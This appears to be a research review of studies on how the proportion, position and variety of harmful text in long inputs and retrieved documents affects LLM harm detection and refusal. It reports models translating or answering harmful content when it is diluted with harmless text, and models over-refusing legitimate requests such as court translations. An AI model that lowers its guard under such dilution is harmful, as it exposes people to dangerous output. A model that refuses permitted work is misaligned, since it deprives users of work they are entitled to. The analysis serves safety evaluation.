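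The number of harmful sentences alone can't explain why recall fell when harmless ones were added, and length alone can't explain why it rose when the length was fixed. The harmful share could explain both results, but probably not everything in the study. Ghorbanpour and Fraser also report that recall falls as inputs get longer. If that holds when the share is constant, length has an effect of its own, and share combined with length explains the results as well as count combined with length. For example, a 600-token list that is 50% harmful and a 6,000-token list that is 5% harmful both contain about ten harmful sentences. If recall is lower in the longer list, either its length or its smaller share could be responsible.

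The position test used lists of 1,500 tokens with a 25% harmful share. The models generally did best when the harmful sentences were in the first third of the list and worst when they were in the last, although Mistral did slightly better with the middle third on two datasets. Putting all the harmful sentences in one third makes that third 75% harmful without changing the share in the whole list. Results for lists with the harmful sentences spread throughout were typically close to the average of the three versions that grouped them in one third, which suggests that the share in the whole list matters more than the share among a sentence's immediate neighbours.

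The weak results for the last third may partly come from the answer format. The models had to list the sentence numbers in ascending order, so a model that stopped too soon would miss the last harmful sentences. Stopping early could also lower recall in long lists. But if models often did this, they would probably have flagged too few sentences overall, and Ghorbanpour and Fraser found that the totals were about right.

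### The right number of sentences, but the wrong ones

The models flagged far too many sentences when judging them one at a time. Llama labelled 71% of the sentences in the hate speech dataset as hateful, though only 38% were. In the mixed lists, the share of sentences that a model flagged stayed close to the true harmful share, both when that share rose in lists of a fixed length and when harmless sentences were added. The models still missed many harmful sentences and flagged harmless ones instead. Ghorbanpour and Fraser suggest that a list helps a model estimate how many sentences are harmful, but doesn't provide enough evidence to identify which ones.

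A classifier can report the correct number of positive items in a list even when it labels many items wrongly. *Quantifying With Only Positive Training Data* (dos Reis, de Sousa and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a classifier that receives 1,000 positive and 500 negative items. It misses 170 of the positives and wrongly flags 170 of the negatives, so it reports 1,000 positives despite getting 340 labels wrong.

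Errors can cancel like this by luck at one harmful share, but not at every share. The share of sentences that a detector flags is

flagged share = sR + (1 − s)F

If R and F are constant, the flagged share is a straight line with a slope of R − F, and for an imperfect detector it equals the true share at only one point. The detector with 80% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate flags 13.5% of the sentences when 5% are harmful and 45% when half are. Its total is right only when 33% are harmful. A model that gets the total roughly right from 5% to 50%, while missing many harmful sentences, must be changing its recall, its false-alarm rate or both as the share changes. This pattern is much better evidence of sensitivity to proportion than any of the precision figures.

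The total is exactly right when the number of misses equals the number of false alarms:

s(1 − R) = (1 − s)F

A model's recall may be higher in lists with more harmful sentences because it flags any sentence more readily. Suppose, for illustration, that a model flags as many sentences as are actually harmful, and that its recall rises from 40% when 5% of the sentences are harmful to 70% when 50% are. The share of harmless sentences it wrongly flags must then rise from about 3% to 30%. Its d′, which measures how well it separates harmful from harmless sentences, falls from about 1.6 to about 1.0. Ghorbanpour and Fraser report that the models became worse at recognising harmless sentences as the share of harmful ones rose.

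A more direct test would place the same sentence among harmless neighbours and then among hateful ones. *Judged in Company* (2026), a study of how a model's judgement of one item depends on the other items in the prompt, prepared sets of online comments for such a test. The neighbours included comments that every annotator had rated as hate speech and others that every annotator had rated as harmless. The paper does not report results from this test.

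### The reported peak at 25%

Ghorbanpour and Fraser state in their abstract that performance peaks when 25% of the content is harmful and declines when harmful content is very sparse or dominant. They tested no share above 50%, so they have no results for lists that are mostly harmful. For Llama, recall and precision both kept rising up to 50%. The measure that levelled off or fell after 25% was *macro-F1*, the average of the F1 scores for the harmful and harmless classes. An F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall for one class.

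*A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) shows that macro-F1, unlike the average of the two classes' recalls, depends on how common each class is, even if the classifier's recall on each class stays the same. The table below gives macro-F1 for two imaginary detectors, each with a fixed recall and false-alarm rate.

| Harmful share | Macro-F1 with 80% recall and 10% false alarms | Macro-F1 with 50% recall and 10% false alarms |
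|---|---|---|
| 5% | 69% | 61% |
| 10% | 76% | 67% |
| 25% | 84% | 71% |
| 50% | 85% | 69% |

The detector with 50% recall behaves identically at all four shares, yet it scores best at 25%. This calculation doesn't reproduce the real models' curves, because those models did change their behaviour, but it shows that a peak in macro-F1 needs no special explanation. Ghorbanpour and Fraser suggest that the models have an implicit expectation of how common harmful content usually is. A fixed expectation should make them flag too many sentences in lists with little harm and too few in lists with a lot, which fits poorly with totals that follow the true share.

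The revised version of the paper, *On the Sensitivity of Instruction-tuned LLMs to Harmful Sentences in Long Inputs* (2026), uses Llama 3.1 and extends the range down to inputs with a 1% share of harmful sentences. Its abstract still describes a peak at moderate shares, but now in "sensitivity", which in statistics is another name for recall. Recall had no such peak in the original results.

The lower end of the range may matter more than the peak. *The First Drop of Ink* also varied the share of misleading documents in long inputs of a fixed length. Accuracy fell sharply when a small fraction of the documents were misleading, and further increases lowered it only slightly more. The same pattern may not hold for harmful sentences in a list, but if it does, a test that starts at 5% could miss much of the change.

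### From finding harm to refusing

The prompt told all of these models to look for harmful sentences. A model told only to translate the same sentences may fail to act on harm that it could have identified if asked. However, a model doesn't need to find every harmful sentence to refuse. If it finds six out of ten, its recall is only 60%, but six are reason enough to decline. Recall per sentence is most relevant to refusal when the list contains only one harmful sentence, as it does on average in a 600-token list with a 5% harmful share.

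The lists also differ from ordinary documents because their sentences are random and unconnected. Ghorbanpour and Fraser note that this may make the task easier, since a model doesn't have to follow a narrative. But in a real document, the surrounding text could help a model recognise an insinuation that is ambiguous by itself.

The three models are small and old, and larger ones may handle lists better. In *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*, Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026) tested eight commercial models on 3,962 tweets that experts had classified. Six stayed within 2 percentage points of their single-item accuracy with up to 100 items in a prompt. But when the category is rare, accuracy can stay high despite a large loss of recall. If 5% of the items are harmful, a fall in recall from 80% to 60% lowers accuracy by only one percentage point.

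## Harmless tasks on documents that are partly harmful

Chu and colleagues gave models harmful text and a task other than finding the harm, such as translation or summarisation, and recorded whether the output was harmful. Their main evaluation used text that was harmful throughout, and a smaller follow-up mixed harmful and harmless text in different proportions.

### Nine tasks and 1,357 passages

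The passages cover ten categories from OpenAI's moderation policy, including hate, self-harm, sexual content and graphic violence. Chu and colleagues had a model without safety training write questions in each category, discarded duplicates and poor questions by hand, and had the same model answer the rest. The resulting passages average 230 to 390 tokens, depending on the category. To check that invented text was a fair substitute for real text, they also rewrote 200 harmful posts from the forum 4chan. The 184 rewrites that were still harmful drew almost the same responses as the originals.

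Each of nine models received every passage with each of nine tasks, producing 12,213 responses per model. OpenAI's Moderation API, an automatic classifier, labelled each response harmful or harmless. It agreed with human annotators on 81% of a sample of 600. The *harmful-response rate* is the percentage of responses labelled harmful.

| Main source of the content | Task | Harmful-response rate, mean of nine models |
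|---|---|---|
| The supplied text | Translate | 51.2% |
| | Summarise | 40.0% |
| | Polish | 31.9% |
| The text and the model's own knowledge | Explain | 35.2% |
| | Write a story | 32.5% |
| | Extend | 26.8% |
| The model's own knowledge | Suggest ways to spread the content | 14.5% |
| | Write posts in the same style | 9.5% |
| | Write posts on the same topic | 7.1% |

The differences between tasks partly reflect how much of the text each one reproduces. A translation contains the harmful passage unless the model refuses, skips it or garbles it, but a model can write a harmless post on the same topic without refusing. Some tasks at the bottom of the table also stop looking harmless once the text is attached. For example, asking for ways to spread each point of a violent text is close to a harmful request, so a model may refuse it because of the task.

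For the same reason, a low harmful-response rate doesn't show that a model refuses often. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) audited 200 Chinese and Hindi answers from four small models that a judge had labelled non-harmful. Only 40% were genuine refusals, while 51.5% either declined because of the language or failed to produce a usable answer. In larger models, most of the non-harmful answers were refusals. Chu and colleagues' annotators found the opposite mismatch in replies that announced a refusal and then supplied a "more polite version" that was still harmful.

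The next table gives the rates by model, calculated from the average number of harmful responses per passage. (Chu and colleagues also report averages over tasks, which agree closely except for Llama 2, at 8.7%, and Llama 3, at 4.3%.)

| Model | All categories | Hate | Graphic violence | In the proportion experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (8B) | 2.0% | 0.2% | 17.3% | yes |
| Llama 2 (7B) | 7.6% | 0.0% | 36.2% | yes |
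| Gemma (7B) | 11.8% | 0.1% | 45.4% | yes |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 21.2% | 2.7% | 40.1% | yes |
| GPT-5.2 | 35.5% | 15.4% | 71.3% | no |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38.9% | 20.9% | 79.9% | no |
| Vicuna (7B) | 43.0% | 15.1% | 59.0% | yes |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 43.8% | 19.1% | 66.4% | no |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.8% | 14.7% | 64.5% | yes |

Llama 3's low rate fits *Translate, then Detect* (2025), where Llama 3 declined to translate some toxic text that a classifier was supposed to screen. In *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts*, Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues (2026) found a similar contrast between model families when they asked five open models to translate and summarise passages about sexual and violent crimes from Swiss court rulings, which is routine work for the court's staff. Llama 3.3 refused about 7% of the requests and Qwen3 refused none.

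Their results also suggest caution about Chu and colleagues' translation figures, which all come from translation into Traditional Chinese. Llama 3.3 refused 13.6% of requests to translate passages into French but only 1.9% of requests to translate the same passages into German.

GPT-5.2 produced harmful output more often than the much older GPT-4 Turbo, and Chu and colleagues conclude that newer models are not necessarily safer. Some of the difference may be deliberate. *SpecEval* (2025) quotes a rule from OpenAI's *Model Spec* that models should comply with limited requests to translate or summarise text the user supplies, even if the output would otherwise be disallowed. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* likewise counts refusing to translate sensitive text as an error.

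The settings may also affect the results. Chu and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, to 0.01. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2*, the model accepts a temperature setting only when its step-by-step reasoning is off, so GPT-5.2 must have answered without reasoning. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommends a temperature of 1.0 for Gemini 3 models, which reason by default. The results therefore don't show how GPT-5.2 would respond with reasoning on, or how Gemini 3 Pro would respond at its recommended temperature.

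### From one piece in ten to ten in ten

For the proportion experiment, Chu and colleagues shortened the 94 hateful passages to about 100 tokens each and took harmless pieces of the same length from news sites. Each input began with one to ten copies of a hateful passage and was filled up to ten pieces with harmless ones, so the harmful share ranged from 10% to 100%. Two people labelled the responses by hand because the automatic classifiers had proved unreliable when the length and proportion of harmful content varied.

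Four models translated the hateful piece less often when it filled the input than when it made up 10% of it. The rate of harmful translations fell by 48.9 percentage points for Gemma, 34.4 for Llama 2, 32.2 for GPT-4 Turbo and 28.9 for Llama 3. With about 90 passages, chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than 15 points, so even the smallest drop is convincing. But the decline was not steady from one share to the next.

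The proportion of hateful text made almost no difference to GPT-3.5 Turbo, which rarely refused to translate it. Vicuna's output became less stable as the proportion fell. It produced fewer harmful translations at low proportions, mainly because its output was poor rather than because it refused. When the task was to write posts on the same topic, the trends were similar but much smaller, with a difference of 7.4 points for GPT-4 Turbo.

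The user wanted the news pieces translated too, so they were not filler in the sense used for *LongGuard*. They may also have made the hateful paragraph look like a quotation, which could give a model a reason to translate it unrelated to its share of the input.

This experiment did not include GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro or Qwen3. The closest evidence comes from Chu and colleagues' test of external filters, in which GPT-5.2 gave harmful translations of at least 95.7% of the hateful passages when harmless news articles surrounded them. That test had no unfiltered run on the passages alone, so it can't show whether the articles made a difference.

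### Copies, position and variety

In the proportion experiment, the amount of harmful text rose along with its share. Chu and colleagues helped separate the two with a length experiment, in which they repeated one hateful piece until the input filled as much as half of a model's context window. This kept the share at 100%. For Gemma, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Vicuna, the rate of harmful translations fell only slightly, and confused replies accounted for the fall. Gemma and GPT-4 Turbo did not refuse more often as the copies accumulated, which suggests that the amount of harmful text did not determine whether they refused.

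Together, the two experiments imply that adding nine copies to a single hateful piece made little difference to whether these two models translated it, while adding nine news pieces made them much more likely to do so. Length alone can't explain this, because both additions are equally long. Both results fit an effect of the harmful share, which the copies leave unchanged and the news pieces lower. They would also fit if the number of hateful pieces and the total length had exactly offsetting effects, but that is equivalent to an effect of the harmful share.

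For Llama 2 and Llama 3, however, the rate of harmful translation rose by up to 7.8 and 21.1 percentage points, respectively, near the maximum length, although the input was still entirely hateful. If refusal depended only on the share of harmful content, these rates would not have changed, so length itself seems to have weakened the models' refusals. Both models had produced almost no harmful responses to hateful text in the main evaluation, so the experiment could hardly have shown extra copies reducing them.

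The position of the harmful content also mattered. Chu and colleagues placed one hateful piece among four harmless ones and moved it through the five positions, keeping its share of the input at 20%. Llama 3's rate of harmful translations peaked at 80.0% when the piece was in the middle, and Llama 2's peaked at 51.1% when it was fourth. For Gemma and GPT-4 Turbo, the rate was lowest when the piece came last. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Vicuna produced fewer harmful translations when the piece was in the middle than when it came first, but only because they tended to skip the middle of the text when translating.

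In the proportion experiment, the input ended with a news piece at every share below 100% and with hateful text at 100%. Some of the drop between 10% and 100% may therefore be an effect of position. Comparing 10% with 90% would avoid the problem, but Chu and colleagues give exact figures only for the two extremes and show the rest in a graph.

The best test of whether the share of harmful content alone determines a model's response is to compare several copies of one hateful piece with the same number of different hateful pieces. Both inputs are entirely harmful and about the same length, so if only share, count or length mattered, models would respond to both in the same way. But Gemma, Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-4 Turbo all produced fewer harmful translations when the pieces differed. GPT-4 Turbo's rate was 30 percentage points lower with five different pieces than with five copies. GPT-3.5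 Turbo and Vicuna showed no significant difference.

One explanation is that different passages give a model separate chances to detect harm. If a model has a 20% chance of recognising each of five unrelated passages as harmful, it has a 67% chance of recognising at least one (1 − 0.8⁵). Five copies of a passage that it fails to recognise may not make a refusal more likely. Alternatively, the model may react to the most blatant passage, and a varied set is more likely to include a blatant one. Chu and colleagues drew the additional passages from the same four for all 90 test passages, so one or two that reliably trigger refusals could account for much of the result. Repeating the test with additional passages chosen at random for each test passage would show whether variety itself matters.

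The table compares three simple accounts with the results for the four models that showed a clear effect of proportion. "Fewer" and "more" refer to harmful translations.

| Change to the input | Result | If only share matters | If only count matters | If only the most blatant passage matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies replace harmless pieces | fewer | fewer | fewer | no change |
| More copies, no harmless pieces | little change, or more in the Llama models | no change | fewer | no change |
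| The harmful piece moves | varies | no change | no change | no change |
| Different harmful pieces replace copies | fewer | no change | no change | fewer |

None of the three accounts fits every row. A better-fitting account is that a model reacts to the strongest sign of harm it finds, and that harmless text and an unfavourable position make each sign harder to find. If so, proportion should matter more in ordinary documents than in this experiment, because a longer harmful section usually adds new material instead of repeating one paragraph.

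All of these follow-up experiments used hateful text, the category that the models handled most cautiously in the main evaluation. On average, they gave harmful responses to hateful passages 9.8% of the time, against 53.5% for graphic violence. Because the models would probably refuse a hateful passage on its own, surrounding it with harmless text can make refusal less likely. If a model already translates most descriptions of graphic violence, adding harmless text cannot reduce its refusals by nearly as much, as with GPT-3.5 Turbo on hateful text. The drops of 29 to 49 points may therefore not carry over to other categories, even for the same models.

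### Asking the model to check first

Harmful translations fell sharply when the models had to check the content first, which suggests that they don't always look for harm. Chu and colleagues also told the models not to check, which raised GPT-4 Turbo's rate of harmful translations by 23.4 percentage points over the ordinary prompt but barely affected the other five models. GPT-4 Turbo apparently did some checking by default, which the instruction could suppress. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate could not rise because it already translated every passage under the ordinary prompt.

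The prompt that included a check also included an instruction to think step by step, so the improvement may come partly from reasoning in general. The close match between the models' safety verdicts and their actions is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model that classified every text as harmful and refused every task would match perfectly.

In another experiment, Chu and colleagues asked models for posts about a fictional character, based either on the hateful text alone or on that text and the model's own knowledge. Restricting the model to the supplied text raised the harmful-response rate by 31.9 points for GPT-4 Turbo, 23.4 for Vicuna, 12.8 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 8.5 for Gemma, while Llama 2 and Llama 3 produced no harmful posts either way. Chu and colleagues infer that models filter their own knowledge more strictly than supplied text. The results are consistent with that, but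 a simpler explanation is that a model allowed to use its own knowledge has harmless material to write about instead.

A model asked to translate a harmful text might not check it for harm, possibly because its activations represent the request mainly as a translation. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* reports that, in the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, a simple classifier could identify the task from the activations with 80% accuracy at the first layer and 99% by the sixth. Harmless requests that the model wrongly refused stayed grouped with other requests for the same task instead of forming a group of refusals. But each task had its own standard wording, which makes it easy to identify, so the early accuracy is weak evidence of what drives the model's decision.

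In 2024, *Cross-Task Defense* found that training models on harmful documents paired with ordinary language tasks made them much better at handling such documents safely, but somewhat less useful.

Telling a model to check for harmful content may not remove the effect of proportion. Chu and colleagues tested such an instruction only on hateful passages with no harmless text around them. Ghorbanpour and Fraser asked models only to find the harmful sentences in lists, and the models still missed more of them when the harmful share was low.

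## Harmful and harmless passages in retrieved documents

In the document tasks, the user supplied the text, but many assistants search for text on the user's behalf, usually by *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG). A search program compares the user's question with a collection of passages and picks the few that match best. Some programs match words, giving rare words more weight, while others compare numerical representations of meaning. The software then puts the passages in a prompt alongside the question, often with an instruction to rely on them, and the model writes an answer.

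A question about when the mine opened might bring back five passages, one of which is the weapon passage. Because these systems usually retrieve a fixed number of passages, a harmful one takes the place of a harmless one. The harmful count and the harmful share then rise together, while the length stays roughly constant. (Attackers can also plant harmful text in a document collection deliberately, but the experiments below don't depend on that.)

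The question itself can also be harmful while the retrieved passages are harmless. A model that decided whether to refuse based only on the proportion of harmful content would answer a harmful question if most of the input was harmless passages, and would refuse a harmless question if most of it was harmful passages.

### Harmless questions among harmful passages

*Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2025) introduces a dataset called RAGRefuse to measure the first mistake. Each of its 2,970 prompts combines a question with three, five or seven passages in one of 15 patterns, such as all harmless, all harmful, or two harmless passages followed by a harmful one. The harmful questions and passages come from existing safety datasets, and a language model wrote harmless counterparts in the same field, such as medicine, chemistry or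 law. About half of the questions are harmless.

The over-refusal rate on the 495 test prompts was 53.4% for Llama-3.1-8B and 4.7% for Qwen1.5-7B. Maskey and colleagues also describe a way to steer a model's activations away from such refusals.

The paper attributes Qwen's low rate to its being a reasoning model that reflects before it answers, but Qwen1.5-7B is an ordinary chat model that does this only when asked. Its rate may be low because it rarely refuses anything. The main results don't include the refusal rate for harmful questions, which would show whether this is true.

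The reported rates of 53.4% and 4.7% also don't match the number of harmless questions. The test set has 263 harmless questions and 232 harmful ones. No whole number out of 263 gives either rate, but 124 and 11 out of 232 do. Maskey and colleagues may have left out some responses, or someone may have swapped the labels. If the rates describe the harmful questions, they don't measure over-refusal.

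Sets of three harmless passages had little effect on Llama's refusals, but mixed sets, such as one harmful passage between two harmless ones, doubled its refusal rate. Refusals rose steeply as the number of harmful passages increased. They were most common for questions about chemistry, followed by medicine and law, and least common for cybersecurity and miscellaneous topics.

Because the total number of passages is fixed, these results can't separate the effect of the number of harmful passages from the effect of their share. Maskey and colleagues also report that going from three passages to seven with the same pattern increases refusals by about 20 to 25%. The table shows what each type of change to a set of passages holds constant.

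| Change to the set | Harmful passages | Harmful share of passages | Total length |
|---|---|---|---|
| One harmful passage replaces one of three harmless ones | 0 → 1 | 0% → 33% | about the same |
| An all-harmful set grows from three to seven | 3 → 7 | 100% throughout | more than doubles |
| An all-harmless set grows from three to seven | 0 | 0% throughout | more than doubles |

The share of harmful passages stays at 100% as an all-harmful set grows, so if refusals rise, the cause must be the number of harmful passages, the total length, or something that changes with them, such as the variety of the passages. The all-harmless set would help to decide between these, because only its length changes. Mixed sets can't isolate a cause as clearly, because no mixture of seven passages has exactly the same harmful share as a mixture of three. One harmful passage in three is 33%, while two in seven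 is 29% and three in seven is 43%.

In the translation experiments, adding copies of the same hateful piece did not make Gemma or GPT-4 Turbo more cautious, but adding different hateful pieces did. RAGRefuse also adds different passages, so its results are compatible with these.

Chance alone could easily produce a 25-point difference between two patterns, though, because each pattern has only 33 test prompts, of which about 17 have harmless questions. It is also unclear whether "20 to 25% more" means percentage points or a relative increase, which would be a smaller change.

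### Unable or unwilling

A more basic problem with RAGRefuse is that a model can refuse for reasons unrelated to harm. *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024) sorts refusals into two kinds. In the first, the model should not comply, for instance because doing so would be illegal, and only this kind is a reaction to harm. In the second, the model cannot comply, for instance because the task requires processing images and it has no way to do that.

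Models answering from retrieved documents commonly say that they can't answer, and they are often right to. If the prompt tells a model to answer only from the passages and the answer isn't in them, the model should say that it can't answer. *RefusalBench* (2025) found that models often fail to do this when the passages can't support an answer. *Sufficient Context* (2024) found that when the passages lacked the necessary information, models often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining, and suggests that having any context may make them more confident.

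Maskey and colleagues told the models to use only the information in the passages. If a harmless question about assessing chest pain comes with seven harmful passages, probably none of them answers it, so a model that follows the instruction will decline to answer. The classifier, also a language model, was instructed to look for responses in which the model "cannot, in the sense of will not" answer, but its list of typical refusal phrases also included "I'm unable to" and "I don't have". It had no separate category for missing information, so it may have counted such responses as refusals.

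Some of the 53.4% may therefore be correct behaviour. This also affects the comparison between patterns, because replacing a harmless passage with a harmful one may remove the answer to the question. Refusals could then rise with the harmful share even if harmful content itself had no effect on the model. The doubling in mixed sets is better evidence of a reaction to harm than the results for all-harmful sets, since a mixed set may still contain the answer. A cleaner test would keep one passage that answers the question in every set and vary the rest.

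The two reasons for declining also overlap inside the model. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, wrote 213 matched sets of four prompts. Each set has an unanswerable question about something fictional or otherwise unsupported, a harmful request that a model should refuse, and a closely matched prompt for each that the model should answer. They measured how activations differed between the two prompts in each pair, in three chat models and in retrained versions of those models.

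The two changes pointed in similar directions. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, reached 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most similar. But the overlap was uneven. A simple classifier trained to separate the harmful requests from their counterparts was also 80 to 86% accurate on the unanswerable questions, while one trained on the unanswerable questions was only 58 to 63% accurate on the harmful requests, where guessing would give 50%. Son and colleagues conclude that a model first commits to refusing, through a mechanism shared by both kinds of refusal, and that later layers specify the reason.

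The study included only sets in which all six models refused and answered as intended, so the overlap may be less clear in borderline cases. Its unanswerable questions also came without documents. Still, the finding suggests that a strong refusal signal in the activations does not prove that a model has detected harm.

### Harmful questions with four kinds of document

*RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Kathleen Fraser, 2026) does separate the two reasons. All 346 of its questions are harmful, the reverse of RAGRefuse's over-refusal test, and they cover 20 categories, from fraud to explosives. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the questions from Wikipedia articles that contain the answers, so each question comes with a known source and a summary of the harmful answer.

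Each of five open models received every question under four conditions:

- with no documents
- with the article that contains the answer
- with articles on the same topic that don't contain the answer
- with random articles on safe topics, such as gardening or bird migration

Supplying the documents directly removes the search program from the experiment, so a system can't look safe just because its search missed the harmful article. A separate model checked that the on-topic articles didn't directly answer the question and that the source article at least partly answered it.

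The table shows the percentage of responses that conveyed the harmful answer from the source article, as judged by Claude Opus 4.7. Two people who checked 100 of these judgements agreed with at least 95% of them. The last row is the mean of the five models.

| Model | No documents | Article with the answer | On-topic articles | Random articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7 | 74.9 | 8.7 | 2.0 |
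| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4 | 41.3 | 4.3 | 0.3 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0 | 90.7 | 18.8 | 0.9 |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4 | 41.0 | 12.7 | 3.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9 | 82.9 | 17.3 | 2.3 |
| Mean | 16.9 | 66.2 | 12.4 | 1.7 |

Adding the source article to the prompt raises the mean to about four times its level without documents. The articles are from an encyclopedia, and the harmful passage may be only a small part of the text, but the models still found it. Some questions are about historical events or minor crimes, so a correct answer isn't always dangerous.

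For that reason, Indira Saravanan and Fraser measured harmfulness separately, counting a response as harmful if at least two of three guard models labelled it unsafe. Harmfulness was lower than accuracy, but for all five models it was also highest with the source article and lowest with random ones. With on-topic articles, harmfulness stayed near or fell below its no-document level for Gemma, Llama and Ministral, rose slightly for Phi and rose clearly for Qwen.

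Harmfulness and accuracy can diverge because accuracy counts only the answer in the source article. A response that gives a different dangerous method, learned in training, may be harmful without being accurate. Qwen's accuracy barely rose with on-topic articles, from 15.9% to 17.3%, so most of the effect would not be visible from the table alone.

Before the experiment, Indira Saravanan and Fraser expected the models that were best at using documents to give the most harmful answers. Instead, when the article with the answer was present, accuracy on harmless questions was negatively correlated with accuracy on harmful ones (−0.70), though five models are too few for that figure to mean much. All five models could use documents, since each answered at least 82% of the harmless questions correctly when it had the right document.

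On the same harmless questions, mean accuracy fell from 87% to 27% when distracting passages accompanied a limited amount of useful evidence. A model might likewise struggle to use a harmful article retrieved among irrelevant ones. The benchmark has no such mixed condition for harmful questions, although one would test the effect of proportion most directly. Harmless documents might weaken a model's refusal while also making the harmful answer harder to find, so the output could become less harmful even though the model had become more willing to help.

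### Why random articles gave the safest answers

Something similar probably explains the last column of the table. In the conditions with documents, the prompt included an instruction to answer using only those documents. A model given three articles about gardening can follow that instruction by replying that they don't mention explosives, without having to decide whether to explain how to make them.

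Indira Saravanan and Fraser predicted this result and used another model to sort the refusals by reason. Refusals for lack of information generally became more common with on-topic articles and even more common with random ones. For example, when Phi had no documents, it refused on ethical grounds to answer a question about causing fatal car accidents. With random articles, it replied that the documents were about gardening and plants. Both replies are safe, but only the first depends on Phi recognising that the request is harmful.

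The classifier used to sort refusals agreed with human annotators about 85% of the time, and most of the disagreements were over responses that the annotators didn't consider refusals. Some of these said that the documents contained no answer and then gave one from general knowledge. Other responses cited both missing information and ethical rules. The responses classified as refusals therefore include a few answers, and refusals based on missing information can't always be separated from those based on ethical rules.

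The experiment doesn't fully support Indira Saravanan and Fraser's conclusion that a long context alone doesn't make models unsafe, which they base on random articles making models safer. The prompt rules out using the model's own knowledge, so it would hide any increase in willingness to help caused by the extra text. The lengths also weren't matched. The condition with the answer supplied one article, while the other two usually supplied three, with each article cut off at about 12,000 characters. In the one example the paper describes in full, the on-topic articles total nearly 34,000 characters and the random ones about 8,300, slightly less than the single article with the answer.

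If the models were allowed to use their own knowledge whenever the documents fell short, they would have no reason to decline a question just because the documents didn't answer it. Another way to separate the effect of missing information from that of harm would be to pair each harmful question with a harmless one that the same random articles also fail to answer. If a model declined both equally often, it would be reacting to the missing information rather than to harm.

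Guard models partly avoid this problem, because random documents can't make them look safer just by lacking the answer. She and colleagues replaced the five relevant passages with five random ones and found no consistent effect. Random passages changed fewer verdicts on questions than relevant ones did for Llama Guard 3 and the two guards based on gpt-oss models, but more for Llama Guard 4 and slightly more for Llama Guard 2. This suggests that the large advantage of random documents in chat models comes mostly from the missing answer, not from irrelevant text being protective.

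### Can safe documents make answers less safe?

The benchmark was partly a response to a more surprising effect that An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) had reported in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*. They asked 11 models 5,592 harmful questions, with and without the five best-matching Wikipedia paragraphs. With the paragraphs, Llama-3-8B's unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2%, or from about 17 responses to more than 500.

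The retrieved set of passages was safe in 94.7% of cases, but Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers 7.9% of the time even when the set was safe. An and colleagues suggest that harmless text on a related subject can prompt a model to recall dangerous information from its training. They also warn that a low rate of unsafe answers can be misleading. Gemma-7B, for example, appeared safe because it could not do the task.

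Calling a document "safe" is ambiguous, because a harmless paragraph on the chemistry of fertilisers may still help someone who asks how to misuse them. Some of the unsafe answers that An and colleagues attribute to the model's memory could therefore have drawn on the retrieved documents. RAG-Safety-Bench addresses this by checking whether the on-topic articles answer the question, not just whether they look safe.

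Under that stricter test, the effect appeared clearly in only one of five models, Qwen. When asked without documents how to disperse a chemical agent, Qwen refused. With on-topic articles, it acknowledged that they didn't contain the information, then supplied some from memory. With random articles, it only acknowledged that the information was missing. The newer benchmark therefore confirms that the behaviour An and colleagues proposed can happen, but not that it is general. Llama-3.1-8B, a close relative of the model with the jump to 9.2%, was no more harmful with on-topic articles than with none.

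The instruction to use only the documents may account for some of the difference, because it discourages the recall that An and colleagues describe. The questions also differ. Llama-3-8B started from 0.3%, so its figure could rise much more than it could fall.

A third study provides evidence that topic matters and gives a reason to expect models to differ. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, gave eight open models harmful requests along with several kinds of web pages. GPT-4o rated each response from 1 (a safe refusal) to 5 (full compliance).

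| Condition | Mean harmfulness, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| No page | 1.80 |
| On-topic pages, all attitudes | 2.66 |
| On-topic pages that oppose the harmful act | 2.25 |
| Off-topic pages | 1.72 |

Even pages that warned against the harmful act raised the score by 0.45 on average. Nawal and colleagues found that the harmful details in the resulting responses were often absent from the page, which fits An and colleagues' explanation. Off-topic pages had almost no effect, but a model may decline in that case because an irrelevant page doesn't help. The opposing and enabling pages were also different pages, so they may have differed in length and authority as well as in their stance on the act.

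Three of the eight models also appear in RAG-Safety-Bench, and their results in the two studies are fairly similar. With opposing pages, Qwen2.5-7B's score rose from 1.97 to 2.90, but neither Gemma-3-12B (2.02 to 1.97) nor Llama-3.1-8B (1.76 to 1.93) showed a reliable increase. Nearly half of Llama's responses across all the on-topic pages were only requests to fetch a page, which may have held its score down. The effect of safe, relevant text therefore seems real but depends strongly on the model. Among commercial models, scores for GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet rose by less than 0.1, compared with 0.39 and 0.61 for two versions of Gemini.

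Models also become less cautious when they can choose their own search queries. In *SafeSearch* (2025), the model that was safest without search gave harmful answers to 1.9% of one set of harmful prompts, and to 11.2% when it could search. In *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) gave five models access to Wikipedia, and the models' mean refusal rate fell from 97% to 80% on one set of harmful prompts and from 84% to 63% on another. Missing information can't explain a fall in refusals, since it gives a model another reason to decline.

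In a follow-up with one small Llama model, Yu and colleagues found that a single retrieved document caused most of this loss of caution, and that retrieving ten at a time over four rounds of searching added little. Several of the guards tested by She and colleagues showed the same pattern. Yu and colleagues infer that the presence of retrieved text matters and its quantity doesn't.

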